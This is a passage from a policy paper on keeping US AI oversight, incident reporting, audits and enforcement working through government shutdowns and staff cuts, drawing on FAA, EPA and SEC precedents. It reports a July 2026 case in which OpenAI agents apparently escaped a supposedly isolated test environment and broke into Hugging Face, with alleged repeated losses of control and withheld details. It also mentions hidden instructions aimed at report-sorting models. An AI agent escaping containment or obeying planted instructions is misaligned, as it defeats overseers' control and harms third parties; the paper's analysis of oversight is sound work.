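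But when reports go to two offices, each may assume that the other is handling them, and every extra copy is another chance for a leak. Legislators can reduce the confusion by naming one office as the lead and requiring the other to step in if the lead does not respond. They need to settle this in advance. For example, NHTSA says federal law prevents it from giving confidential details of crash reports to state governments, so a state could not simply take over reading the reports in an emergency.

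If nobody at the first office records a decision on a serious report within 72 hours, the reporting system could automatically alert a named officer at the second. If another 72 hours pass without a reply, the developer would have to switch off or restrict the feature that caused the incident until someone replies. Unlike pausing deadlines during a shutdown, this also works when an office is open but understaffed.

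Staff could stop a simple timer by opening reports without reading them, so it should stop only when a named person records how serious the incident is and what will happen next. Developers would also object to having a product restricted because a government office is slow. They would accept the restriction more readily if it covered only the affected feature and applied only to incidents that could cause death or serious injury. Some might describe an incident as minor to avoid the restriction, so the penalty for misclassifying an incident would have to cost them more than the restriction would.

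### Publishing reports without exposing secrets

Publishing incident reports lets outsiders read them when officials cannot. NHTSA publishes updated crash data every month, and it warned companies in its order that it would treat only three items as possible trade secrets: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Journalists, insurers and state officials can examine the rest.

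NHTSA does not collect the total distance each company's cars have driven, so a company with many crashes may just have many cars on the road. Someone has to remove personal details before each data release, so a government shutdown could stop the monthly updates.

California and New York exempted AI incident reports from their public records laws, for good reasons. A report may describe a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, and publishing it would help attackers. Companies may also write less frankly if they expect their reports to be used in lawsuits. But secrecy also prevents the public from finding out whether anyone reads the reports.

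A law could separate the two kinds of information. Thirty days after receiving a report, the system could automatically publish the date, the type of incident, the developer's name and whether an official had reviewed the report. The description would stay confidential until an official decided to release it. Because the law would specify the published items in advance, nobody would have to edit them during a closure. Attackers could still learn from an entry that a particular company had an unsolved problem. For the most dangerous types of incident, the system could publish only the number of reports received and the number still unread.

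### Preserving the evidence

By the time an official opens a report months late, the evidence may be gone. Developers routinely delete logs to save storage and protect users' privacy, and they often update or replace their models. A law could require developers to preserve the relevant logs, the exact model version and its settings as soon as they report an incident, and to keep them until the authority says they are no longer needed or a fixed period ends. This duty would take effect without any action by the authority's staff.

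The EU rule is weaker. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, so it can go ahead even if nobody has read its notice. This means a provider can fix a dangerous fault without waiting for a reply. Requiring the developer to preserve a copy lets it repair the live system and still keep the faulty version for investigators.

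The main drawback of keeping logs is the risk to privacy. They may contain people's conversations, medical questions or company secrets, and a large archive attracts thieves. The duty to keep logs should therefore cover only material connected to the incident. Encrypting the logs and requiring anyone who opens them to record why would reduce the risk further.

### Letting software sort the reports

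Software can sort reports by urgency. If the form asks about deaths, injuries and whether the incident is still going on, a few simple rules are enough, and auditors can check them. A language model could also be used to find written accounts from several developers that describe the same attack. This would be most useful when an office reopens to weeks of unread reports.

Software is least reliable at ranking reports of new kinds of danger, which matter most in AI oversight. A program trained on past incidents may give a low rank to anything unlike them. A developer could word a report so that it ranked low, and an attacker could flood the system or hide instructions to the language model in a report. The office would also face a conflict of interest if it used a company's model to judge that company's incidents. The Philadelphia tip is a small example of what filtering can miss. Marking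 it as spam was reasonable because it was false, but people have little reason to ask where a message came from once it is labeled spam.

An office can limit these risks by using software to rank reports for staff to read, but not to close any. Staff should also read a random sample of the low-ranked reports to find out what the software gets wrong.

### The danger of too many reports

Wider reporting rules could overwhelm a small staff. If companies fear a penalty for every missed incident, their lawyers will tell them to report everything. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), asked NHTSA to count the five-day deadline for reporting serious crashes in business days, which would have given companies more time to decide what to send. NHTSA refused, noting that companies can update a report later. It also rejected proposals for independent checks before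 filing, because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. Early reports are therefore often incomplete or mistaken, and someone has to sort out the errors.

For frontier AI, too few reports currently seem to be a greater risk than too many. The California and New York incident definitions leave out most events that fall short of serious harm, such as a model contacting the police on its own. Twenty similar events at different companies would suggest a shared fault, even though each may be trivial by itself.

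Legislators could require only a short form with a few fixed fields for minor incidents, and a written account when the harm was serious. Software could count the short forms and alert staff when one type of incident became more common. Staff would then spend their time on the serious reports and on sudden changes in the counts. The office might still prefer not to collect minor reports, for fear that after an accident victims would ask why nobody had acted on them. A law could reduce that fear by stating that officials need not read each short form but must respond when the counts pass a published level.

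## Funding and back-ups for the duties that must not stop

Receipts, copies and automatic alerts keep an incident report from getting lost, but someone has to be at work to act on it. Before a shutdown begins, Congress can give a small team funding that does not lapse, or require the team by law to keep working. It can also name someone else to do the job if the team is gone.

### Money that does not lapse

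Under the Commerce Department's plan for the October 2025 shutdown, which work could continue depended largely on how it was funded. Most research at NIST would stop. CAISI could continue only "certain activities" funded "through means other than annual appropriations", according to the passage quoted in Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech*. The passage did not name the activities or mention danger. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen had to stop if it relied on annual funds, unless the department excepted the testers, while less urgent work with other funding could continue.

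NIST's semiconductor work continued on money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking (Zhang, 2025, *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown*). NIST as a whole expected to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees (Friedman, 2025, *Shutdown plans*).

Agencies already use several kinds of money that outlast a funding lapse.

| Kind of money | Example | During a lapse | Main weakness |
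|---|---|---|---|
| Balances left from earlier years | Energy Department | Work continues for a few days | The balance soon runs out |
| Multi-year appropriation | FAA research in 2013, on three-year money | Work continues until the money is spent or expires | Congress must renew it |
| Fees that need yearly permission | FDA drug review | Work continues on reserves | The agency cannot accept new fees |
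| Fees with standing permission | EPA's pesticide programme | Work continues on old and new fees | Payers may gain influence |
| Transfers from a self-funded body | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Work continues | Congress can cut the transfer |

Leftover balances give the least protection. The Department of Energy (2025) spends them first and, once they are gone, keeps only its excepted functions running. In its plan, the department expected no disruption if the 2025 lapse lasted five days or less, according to *DOE can keep running for up to five days before big changes* (Barber, 2025). The FAA's research arm was much better protected in 2013 because its previous year's appropriation was available for three years, according to AOPA's *Aircraft registry, knowledge tests snarled by shutdown*.

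A reserve for CAISI would be cheap. The centre's budget is at most $10 million a year, or about $27,000 a day, so $1.2 million would have funded the whole centre through the 43-day shutdown, and about $3.3 million would cover 120 days. Agencies normally have one fiscal year to commit an annual appropriation, but Congress can change this with a few words, for example by making part of CAISI's money available until it is spent.

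The law should also state what the reserve is for. Money that remains available during a funding lapse is still limited by purpose, time and amount, as Liu of the Congressional Research Service notes in a set of slides. Shortly before the 2025 shutdown, the White House budget office, OMB (2025), told agencies that their plans should not "repurpose" balances and that it would consider exceptions case by case. CAISI therefore could not have counted on using spare money from another NIST programme.

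Fees protect an agency better if it may spend them without a yearly vote. The EPA can collect annual fees from pesticide companies and spend them even when Congress has not passed a spending bill, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Day 7 of the Government Shutdown*. The EPA's fee programme for industrial chemicals works differently, and the agency left it out of its shutdown plan. An AI law that says only "the agency may charge fees" could produce either kind of programme.

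The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so a late budget doesn't close it. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But in April 2025 the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, until a judge intervened, and in July Congress nearly halved the amount the bureau may draw from the Federal Reserve.

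The Commerce Department had the same problem on a smaller scale. Separate money keeps an office open when Congress is late, but it gives little protection from an administration that wants the office smaller. Axios reported that many employees of both the AI centre and the chips office had lost their jobs earlier in 2025, although the chips office had its own money. The patent office is funded by fees, and the *U.S. Department of Commerce Plan for Orderly Shutdown* (2025) expected it to stay open. But Axios reported that the department sent layoff notices to some patent office staff during the shutdown, and that a judge temporarily blocked them.

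### An exception written into law

Congress can also order an agency to keep particular people at work. It did this for the FAA's Aircraft Registry in Oklahoma City, which records who owns each American aircraft. According to NBAA (2018), the business aviation association, closing the registry halts the purchase, sale and maintenance of aircraft, and sometimes their movement, because all of these need the government's written approval.

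The FAA's aircraft registry closed during the 16-day shutdown of October 2013, disrupting hundreds of transactions worth more than $1.9 billion (Lynch, 2018, *FAA Bill Shields Registry from Budget Whims*). The backlog took several weeks to clear, according to Corporate Jet Investor's *February government shutdown threat overhangs aircraft transactions, AIC Title offers insurance*. The registry closed again in January 2018. Six aviation associations told the Transportation Secretary that she already had the power to staff it because it was vital to protecting life and property, but it reopened only when funding returned.

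Later that year Congress passed an aviation law that requires the FAA, under Section 518, to treat the registry's employees as excepted in a shutdown "to ensure that the office remains open". NBAA (2019) reported that the registry stayed open during the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, and AOPA's *How the government shutdown is affecting the FAA* listed it among the services that would continue in October 2025.

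A legal duty alone does not let an agency work through a funding lapse, but the Justice Department's *Government Operations in the Event of a Lapse in Appropriations* (1995) accepts a law that gives "some additional indication" that Congress wants the activity to continue. Section 518 gives a very clear indication, so Congress did not have to show that the registry saves lives. A bill that put CAISI into law without a similar provision would leave it as exposed to a shutdown as it was in 2025.

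The registry also shows how narrow such a protection can be. In written testimony from February 2019, NBAA (2019) praised the law but complained that several aircraft were delayed because the FAA lawyers whose opinions the registry sometimes needs were on furlough. The law kept aircraft sales moving, but one company could not add two aircraft to its certificate for flights carrying organs for transplant, because that approval came from a different office. An exception for AI testers should therefore also cover the lawyers, computer staff and contracting officers they rely on.

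Excepted staff also go unpaid until the lapse ends, which led some air traffic controllers to miss work in 2025. An experienced AI tester could probably find a better-paid job within weeks. A reserve is therefore better protection than the legal exception, which can serve as a backup if the reserve runs out.

### Whether AI oversight protects life or property

Without a provision like Section 518, CAISI's lawyers would have to apply the general test for excepted work. The Justice Department gives routine maintenance of government vehicles as an example of work that fails this test. A badly maintained car can kill someone, but a short delay in servicing it is not an emergency.

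Reading incident reports is the duty with the best claim to continue. A report that criminals are using a stolen model to attack a hospital describes an immediate danger. Most reports will be less urgent, but staff can't tell which ones without reading them, so there is good reason to keep a few people sorting all of them. Developing standards and doing long-term research would fail the test of immediate danger.

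Whether reviewers can keep working through a shutdown depends on what happens when a review deadline passes without a decision. If the developer may then release the model, the reviewers' absence exposes the public to it, and the case for keeping them at work is fairly strong. That case is weaker under a strict hold, which protects the public by making the developer wait for a decision. By the Justice Department's reasoning, air traffic controllers would not be doing emergency work if aircraft were grounded. A long shutdown would also turn a strict hold into the accidental moratorium that its critics fear.

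The FAA's argument for recalling staff in 2019 offers a way around this. The argument covered approvals of new aircraft, which could not have flown without them, because FAA (2019) counted bringing new aircraft into service as part of "today's private economy". But the Justice Department had been discussing short funding lapses, and it called the right assumption for a long one "not entirely clear".

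Congress could remove the doubt by requiring the director, during any lapse in appropriations, to except from furlough the employees needed to receive and act on incident reports, to examine covered models whose release is due, and to provide legal and technical support for both. The statute should also set a minimum number of employees, because otherwise an unsympathetic director could comply by designating only one.

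### Outside evaluators

Congress cannot pass a law that keeps an office working after its experts have resigned, so anyone designing a back-up also needs to know who could take over. Private evaluators are the nearest candidates. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and that METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

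METR's investigation depended on the company's goodwill, and a company with something to hide could have refused. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings. An evaluator with a public mandate would need its own money for computing, and $400,000 for a single inquiry is 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

Several states have begun to regulate the market for such work. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a category of "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No developer has to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A companion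 law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from doing AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

In July 2026, Illinois required large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Virginia ordered a study of licensing, which may lead to a bill in early 2027. The Massachusetts Senate wants outside evaluators to check the most capable models for catastrophic risks, but the House version of the bill does not require this. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026).

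Most of these laws create auditors, whose job differs from CAISI's. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its safety plan without learning whether the new model can design a pathogen. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release. The Massachusetts provision comes closest to replacing a missing government tester, but it is the one that may not become law.

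Evaluators also have no right of access, so they see only what the developer shows them, and they have no power to delay a release. They probably cannot use the classified information that some tests of weapons risks require. Testing is hard even with full access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as an open technical problem, because evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. The organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

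Stopping developers from choosing their own examiners is the most direct way to address conflicts of interest. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to companies. Auditors would then have no incentive to please a client in order to be rehired. But a federal clearinghouse on annual funding could close on the same day as CAISI. A federal draft outlined by the software vendor Airia has a similar weakness, since it would put state-licensed auditors under CAISI's supervision. A back-up needs funding and supervision that would continue if the office it replaces lost capacity.

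### State agencies and foreign institutes

The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, California's on 1 July and New York's on 1 April, so a late federal budget seldom coincides with a late budget in either state. Unless Congress overrides their laws, both states could keep taking in incident reports during a federal shutdown.

A state could also replace CAISI's tests by hiring an accredited evaluator on a standing contract and asking developers to agree to the evaluator's tests in advance. It would then need staff who could interpret the results and the legal power to act on them. The most likely failure is that the state receives an alarming report but can only check whether the developer broke a published promise.

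The UK's AI Security Institute already tests American models, but only with the companies' permission, and the US government can interrupt its access. When the Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, British testers were presumably among those shut out. If the institute found a dangerous flaw during a shutdown, the American official who normally receives its warnings might be furloughed, so any agreement should name a recipient who will be at work.

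The EU's AI Office is the only foreign body with legal power over the developers, and it keeps that power regardless of events in Washington. In June 2026 the EU appointed the 60 independent experts who advise the office, Stan reports. But the office's powers protect the European market, so they would not cover a model released only in the United States. The office also competes for the same scarce specialists, so it might have little time to spare if CAISI lost its staff in a crisis.

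### What fees may do to the regulator

A regulator that depends on industry money may start to serve the industry's interests. The FDA's industry fees came with target dates for its reviews and, it seems, some rushed approvals. The companies paid for faster reviews, and the agency had reason to provide them, even though no one was bribed.

The danger would be greater in AI because there are few companies to charge. If five developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million, and if one withdrew, several testers would lose their jobs. The clearinghouse proposal makes its fees opt-in, so a company unhappy with an auditor could threaten to leave. CAISI's testing is also voluntary, so charging for each review would give companies a reason to submit fewer models.

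A compulsory levy avoids most of this. Congress could set it by formula, for example in proportion to a developer's spending on computing, and require payment whether or not the company submitted a model that year. The amount should not depend on how quickly the agency works or what it finds. Frontier developers could easily afford it. The remaining drawback is that a levy weakens democratic control, since an agency with its own income answers less to Congress. When Congress narrowed the emergency exception in 1990, the negotiators insisted that the power of the purse belonged to Congress. A fair compromise would be to pay for the reserve and the incident readers from the levy and leave the rest of the budget to the yearly vote.

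### Whether a back-up makes cuts easier

Once private evaluators can do CAISI's work, an administration that wants to close CAISI can argue that it is unnecessary. There is no proven case of this happening to an AI office, but the incentive exists. Back-ups also reduce the pressure to end the shutdown or reverse the staffing cuts that made them necessary. The 2019 shutdown ended on the day that controller shortages halted flights into LaGuardia, and it might have lasted longer if a contractor had been directing air traffic.

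The registry is an example of protection going to those who ask for it. Aircraft dealers and lenders lost money when it closed, and their associations lobbied for years until Congress acted. Safety inspectors had no comparable group of supporters and were on furlough again in 2025. AI developers might also lobby for a guaranteed review office if they had to wait for its approval. The people an unread incident report might have protected are unlikely to lobby, because they usually don't know who they are.

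There is, however, some evidence that separate funding helps protect offices from layoffs. In 2025 the White House budget office urged layoffs in programmes without other funding, so an office with a separate fund would have been a less obvious target. The patent office shows that such a fund was not always enough.

Lawmakers could make it harder to use a back-up as an excuse for leaving an agency understaffed. The stand-in's authority could expire after, say, six months unless Congress renewed it, and the agency could pay for the work from its own budget, so that emptying the office saved no money. The law could also set a minimum number of technical staff and require a public notice whenever the agency fell below it. With an expiry date, a determined administration could leave the posts empty and wait for the stand-in's authority to run out. Having a stand-in is still better on balance.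 Without one, the public would bear the risk of a closed AI office, and a closure that nobody notices creates very little pressure to reopen it.

### Keeping the people

An agency with a secure budget and a willing stand-in still needs people who can do the work. The FDA's fee reserve grew in 2025 while many of the agency's posts stayed empty. For CAISI, Congress could raise pay, shorten hiring and lift the cap on technical experts, as Obernolte wanted. Congress should also require that at least two people can run each critical test, because a small team may have only one specialist in a subject.

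The National Science Foundation's "rotators", scientists on loan to the agency for a few years, mostly from universities, are a useful precedent. About 250 of them and 60 fellows placed by professional associations expected to keep working through the 2025 shutdown because they were paid with money already committed or from outside the agency. CAISI could staff some of its tests this way and keep a list of former rotators willing to return for a few weeks when it is short-staffed. Those who have since joined a frontier developer would have to stay off reviews of that company, which could rule out many of the best candidates in such a small field.

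## Enforcing the rules for the time when nobody was watching

Even a well-funded AI oversight office with a willing stand-in will probably have weeks when nobody checks what developers do. Its staff can investigate those weeks after they return, and companies that expect this have a reason to follow the rules during the closure. Past closures suggest that some companies take advantage when they don't expect anyone to investigate later.

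### What enforcers put aside in 2025

The law firm Proskauer (2025) told its clients that the SEC paused all non-emergency enforcement proceedings when federal funding lapsed on 1 October 2025. Firms that owed documents to SEC examiners still had to meet their deadlines, though nobody would read the documents until the government reopened.

The FTC planned to suspend all its investigations except those into mergers and those where the statute of limitations was about to prevent it from recovering money. Debevoise's *Consequences of a Federal Government Shutdown* (2025) explains that the agency would also ask judges to postpone trials and hearings. Lima-Strong expected this to delay the FTC's antitrust suits against Amazon and Meta. The Justice Department's antitrust division planned to keep about 60% of its nearly 800 staff.

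The FTC's exception protected its legal deadlines but not its evidence. An investigation with four years left before its deadline could wait, even if the company was going to delete the relevant records the following week. AI cases depend heavily on computer logs, so the date the logs are deleted may matter more than the legal deadline.

### Checks on nuclear materials

Regulators also give up checks when they lose staff permanently. About 70,000 contract workers maintain America's nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration, and a much smaller federal staff oversees them. That staff peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 and had shrunk by 11.9% by the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026. The agency's workload at the time was the heaviest since the Cold War.

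The 2025 hiring freeze exempted national security posts, but the agency hired 35 people and lost 256 in four quarters. It laid nobody off, and its budget for salaries and expenses rose. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), which draws these details from the GAO report, adds that officials had scaled back some oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials. One field office lost about 40% of the staff who do that work.

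The officials' account shows that some checks stopped, not that contractors became careless or that any material went missing. But GAO had already linked staffing problems to accidents at another Energy Department office, the one that cleans up nuclear waste. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the office's vacancy rate rose from 17% in GAO's 2024 report to 45% by the end of fiscal 2025. The news outlet NOTUS reported that all four facility oversight jobs were empty at the underground waste repository in Carlsbad, New Mexico.

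When an inspection never takes place, enforcement lawyers have no findings to reopen later. After a long staff shortage, they may not know which sites went uninspected.

### Power plants without inspectors

Researchers can't easily study whether companies behave worse when inspectors are absent, because the usual measurements often stop too. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2020), in *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation*, used satellites instead. During the 2018–19 shutdown, the EPA sent home about 95% of its staff for 30 days, starting a week into the shutdown because the agency had some money left.

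The three economists compared each of 204 coal-fired power plants with itself on the same dates in the previous five winters, adjusting for weather and electricity output. They estimated soot and other fine particles from satellite readings of haze within three kilometres of each plant.

Haze around the plants rose by about 15% during the furlough, but their emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not change significantly. Devices in the chimneys measure these two gases continuously and typically send the results to the EPA automatically, so the inspectors' absence made little difference to them. The economists concluded that operators had temporarily turned off their particle controls. One of the economists wrote in The Invading Sea (2025), an environmental news site, that pollution fell as soon as inspections resumed.

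The study's main weakness is that the shutdown affected every plant at once, leaving no unaffected plants for comparison, so something else about that winter could have made the air hazier. The steady gas readings do not rule this out, because they were taken inside the chimneys, not in the surrounding air. It is also a little surprising that plants reacted so quickly, since state agencies, which carry out most routine air pollution inspections, stayed open. However, the published version, Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, reached the same conclusion with an engineering-based method, which makes a coincidence less likely.

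Their explanation rests on a simple model. A company chooses how much effort, x, to put into following the rules, so as to keep this total as low as possible:

(1 − p(x)) × m × f + g(x)

Here p(x) is the chance that the company complies if it makes effort x, m is the chance of an inspection, f is the fine for a violation, and g(x) is the cost of the effort. The first part is the fine the company can expect to pay. If m falls to zero, effort no longer saves the company any fines, so the company makes less effort. The model leaves out conscience, reputation and lawsuits, which also influence real companies.

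### The 2020 relaxation

In March 2020, the EPA announced that it would not normally penalise companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. It also suggested that it might overlook pollution above permitted limits if the pandemic was the cause. The policy ended that August.

*The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, by Persico and Johnson, compares counties with many sites on the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of industrial polluters, to counties with fewer. After the announcement, pollution rose 11.8% in the counties with more sites relative to the others. Andrew Wheeler, then head of the EPA, dismissed the study, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*.

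The evidence is weaker than the power plant study's because the relaxation came within days of the first lockdowns, and traffic, factory activity and infections may have changed differently in industrial counties than in others that spring. The paper also links the 12% rise in pollution to a 53% rise in COVID-19 cases, an effect so large that it suggests other differences between the counties influenced the results. A smaller study of California counties, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, found signs that oil industries kept polluting at their usual level through the state's lockdown, but was inconclusive about manufacturing.

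The loss of records may have been the more lasting damage. An Associated Press investigation, summarised in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The EPA suspended anti-pollution laws during the pandemic* (2020), found thousands of cases in which facilities stopped monitoring and reporting their pollution. Later inspectors could not find out what those facilities had emitted.

### Whether AI developers would do the same

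A power plant saves money every day that its particle controls are off, and it can turn them back on within hours of the government reopening. An AI developer that skips a safety test saves mostly time, which is valuable when rivals are close, but it cannot undo the omission once the model is released. Developers also have safety staff who might object and large business customers who might leave after a scandal.

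The bigger difference is that American AI developers already face almost no inspections. In the model's terms, m is already close to zero, so a shutdown would barely change it. Developers may already behave as they would if nobody were watching. A shutdown would matter more under a law that created real inspections, because companies would then notice when the inspections stopped.

Automatic monitoring is the part of the power plant study most worth copying. Developers could automatically send an outside custodian a daily record of which model versions were running, which safety filters were on and which safety tests they had finished. The records would be useful later even if nobody read them during a closure. But developers would control the software that produced the records and could tamper with it, as a power company could with its own chimney monitors, so staff would need to check the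 system from time to time.

### Reviewing the closed period

In a look-back review, a regulator that has reopened examines what went ahead while it was closed. The FTC has used something similar for mergers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and may then go ahead unless officials intervene. In 2021 the agency received more filings than it could investigate in time, so it began warning some companies by letter that their deals were still under investigation and that they would be completing them at their own risk. The waiting period also kept running during the 2025 shutdown, according to Debevoise.

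Such letters take little effort to send, but the threat is only as credible as the agency's ability to follow it up. The AI office in the earlier example, which can finish four reviews a month, would miss about six in a 43-day closure. Reviewing all six afterwards would take the whole team six weeks, while new models kept arriving. The office would have to choose a few, perhaps the two that seemed most dangerous and a random pick from the rest. Without the random pick, a developer could work out that its model was too ordinary to be reviewed.

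The look-back should be written into law before any closure, because it can influence developers' behavior only if they expect it. The law should also require developers to notify the office of each release, even while the office is closed. Otherwise, returning staff would have to reconstruct the list from news reports, which would miss models used only internally.

### Legal deadlines and penalties

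The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that in fraud cases this period starts when the fraud occurs, not when the agency discovers it. The period therefore keeps running during weeks when nobody is opening cases.

Congress could pause limitation periods during a funding lapse. In 1942, it suspended the deadline for prosecuting fraud against the government while the country was at war. Companies whose mergers are under close investigation often sign "timing agreements" that, as Debevoise notes, give the government extra time equal to the length of a shutdown.

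But pausing a five-year limitations period for a 43-day shutdown would extend it by only about 2%, so a pause would help only in cases that were about to expire, and only after a formal closure. Starting the period when the office discovers the violation would also help an office that had lost its investigators. Companies would fairly object that they could never be sure an old matter was closed, but an outer limit of perhaps ten years would address most of that concern.

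Penalties for violations during a closure also have to remain enforceable afterward. Officials under pressure may promise leniency, as the EPA did in 2020 and the SEC's staff did in October 2025 by announcing that they would not recommend action over missing prices. Some leniency makes sense, because a company may be unable to get an answer it needs from a closed agency. A law could let officials excuse late paperwork but not a failure to measure or keep records, because a company can file late but can't recover a measurement it never took.

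Suppose a violation normally carries a 20% chance of a $5 million fine, an expected loss of $1 million. If a look-back would catch only 5% of violations from the closed period, the fine in this model would have to be $20 million to have the same effect. Many judges would think it unfair to fine a company four times as much because the regulator was away. It is better to raise the chance of detection through automatic records, and to reserve higher fines for companies that destroy them.

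### An order for the backlog

Returning staff will have more possible cases than they can pursue. After the 2025 shutdown, the SEC published how it would handle its queue of share offerings. An AI office could similarly publish which violations it would pursue first, but do so before the closure.

| Priority | Cases from the closed period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm that is still going on | Quick action can still reduce it |
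| 2 | Evidence that is about to disappear | The case may be impossible in a month |
| 3 | A limitation period that is about to end | The right to a penalty would be lost |
| 4 | Untested models with dangerous abilities | The harm may not have appeared yet |
| 5 | A random sample of everything else | Every developer faces some risk |

The FTC's 2025 plan for its ordinary investigations gave priority only to the third type. Publishing the list would protect the office against accusations of favouritism and help Congress see what the office had left undone. Developers would also learn which violations the office cared about least, so the office should keep the size of the random sample secret.

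### When the model has moved on

If the EPA finds in a look-back that a power plant switched off its filters, it can order the plant to turn them back on. An AI office has no such remedy once others have downloaded a model's weights. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition software it had developed with users' pictures, but that remedy works only when the company controls every copy.

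Once a model's weights are published, the office cannot retrieve them, but it could still fine the developer, require tests before its next release, and warn the people most likely to face an attack.

Models that stay on a company's servers raise a different problem, because developers replace them every few months. By the time an investigator asks about a model from the closed period, the company may have retired it and may argue that the question no longer matters. It still matters if the company lied about the model's tests or if the replacement inherited a flaw from it. The duty to preserve evidence after an incident report would not help if nobody reported an incident. Developers should keep a copy of every model covered by the law, along with its settings and test results, for as long as the government can still bring a case. Storing the weights costs little compared with training the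 model, but developers have to protect each copy from theft.

A small encrypted sample of conversation logs would limit the risk to privacy and still let an investigator see how a model usually behaved, but it would probably miss a rare and dangerous exchange.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general do not depend on federal funding and can investigate conduct that no regulator was watching at the time. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, general claims that do not depend on a law about AI.

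According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports, had worked constructively with Bonta's office and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

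*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices named in the suit. He sued four months after the break-in. But if a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty at $2,500 each would be about $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted every customer misled by the company's safety promises.

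The state's complaint also shows the main weakness of investigating afterwards. Bonta says the extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them, and a subpoena obtains only records that exist and that the company hands over. A law requiring developers to record each loss of control and keep the records would give the next investigator more evidence.

In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states had already sued the company over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed in June, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Cooperation lets states share the cost of experts, but they may all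 pursue the same few well-known incidents and leave others unexamined.

### Private suits and whistleblowers

Private lawsuits can address harm to people or companies that know they were injured and can show who caused it. Hugging Face could probably do both, but the victim of a scam written with an unidentified model could do neither. Nobody can sue over a near miss. Many users have also agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration, which keeps the evidence out of public view.

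When a regulator is closed, a private lawsuit can preserve evidence that no regulator has asked for, but only if that evidence is relevant to the dispute. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this harmed its users' privacy, and its general duty to keep the conversations ended that September.

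Whistleblowers can reveal problems that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about, such as a test that managers skipped while the government was closed. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers. This protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

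Most whistleblowers still need an official who will act on what they report. The federal False Claims Act is a partial exception. It lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government, continue the case if the Justice Department declines to take it over, and receive a share of any money recovered. The Act could apply to a developer that gave a federal agency false safety results when selling it a model, but not to one that misled only the public.

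## Testing a design against a shutdown and a staff cut

Before a shutdown or staff cut, a designer can check on paper whether a regime's default rules, back-ups and later checks would work together. The *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) from FEMA, the US disaster agency, advises organisations on how to keep essential work going. According to HSToday, a security news site, the agency sees "a critical and ongoing need" to prove such plans through tests, training and exercises. The simplest exercise for an AI review office is to calculate the backlog after a 43-day closure, then separately calculate the backlog if the office stays open with a third of its staff gone.

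### A backlog that clears and one that grows

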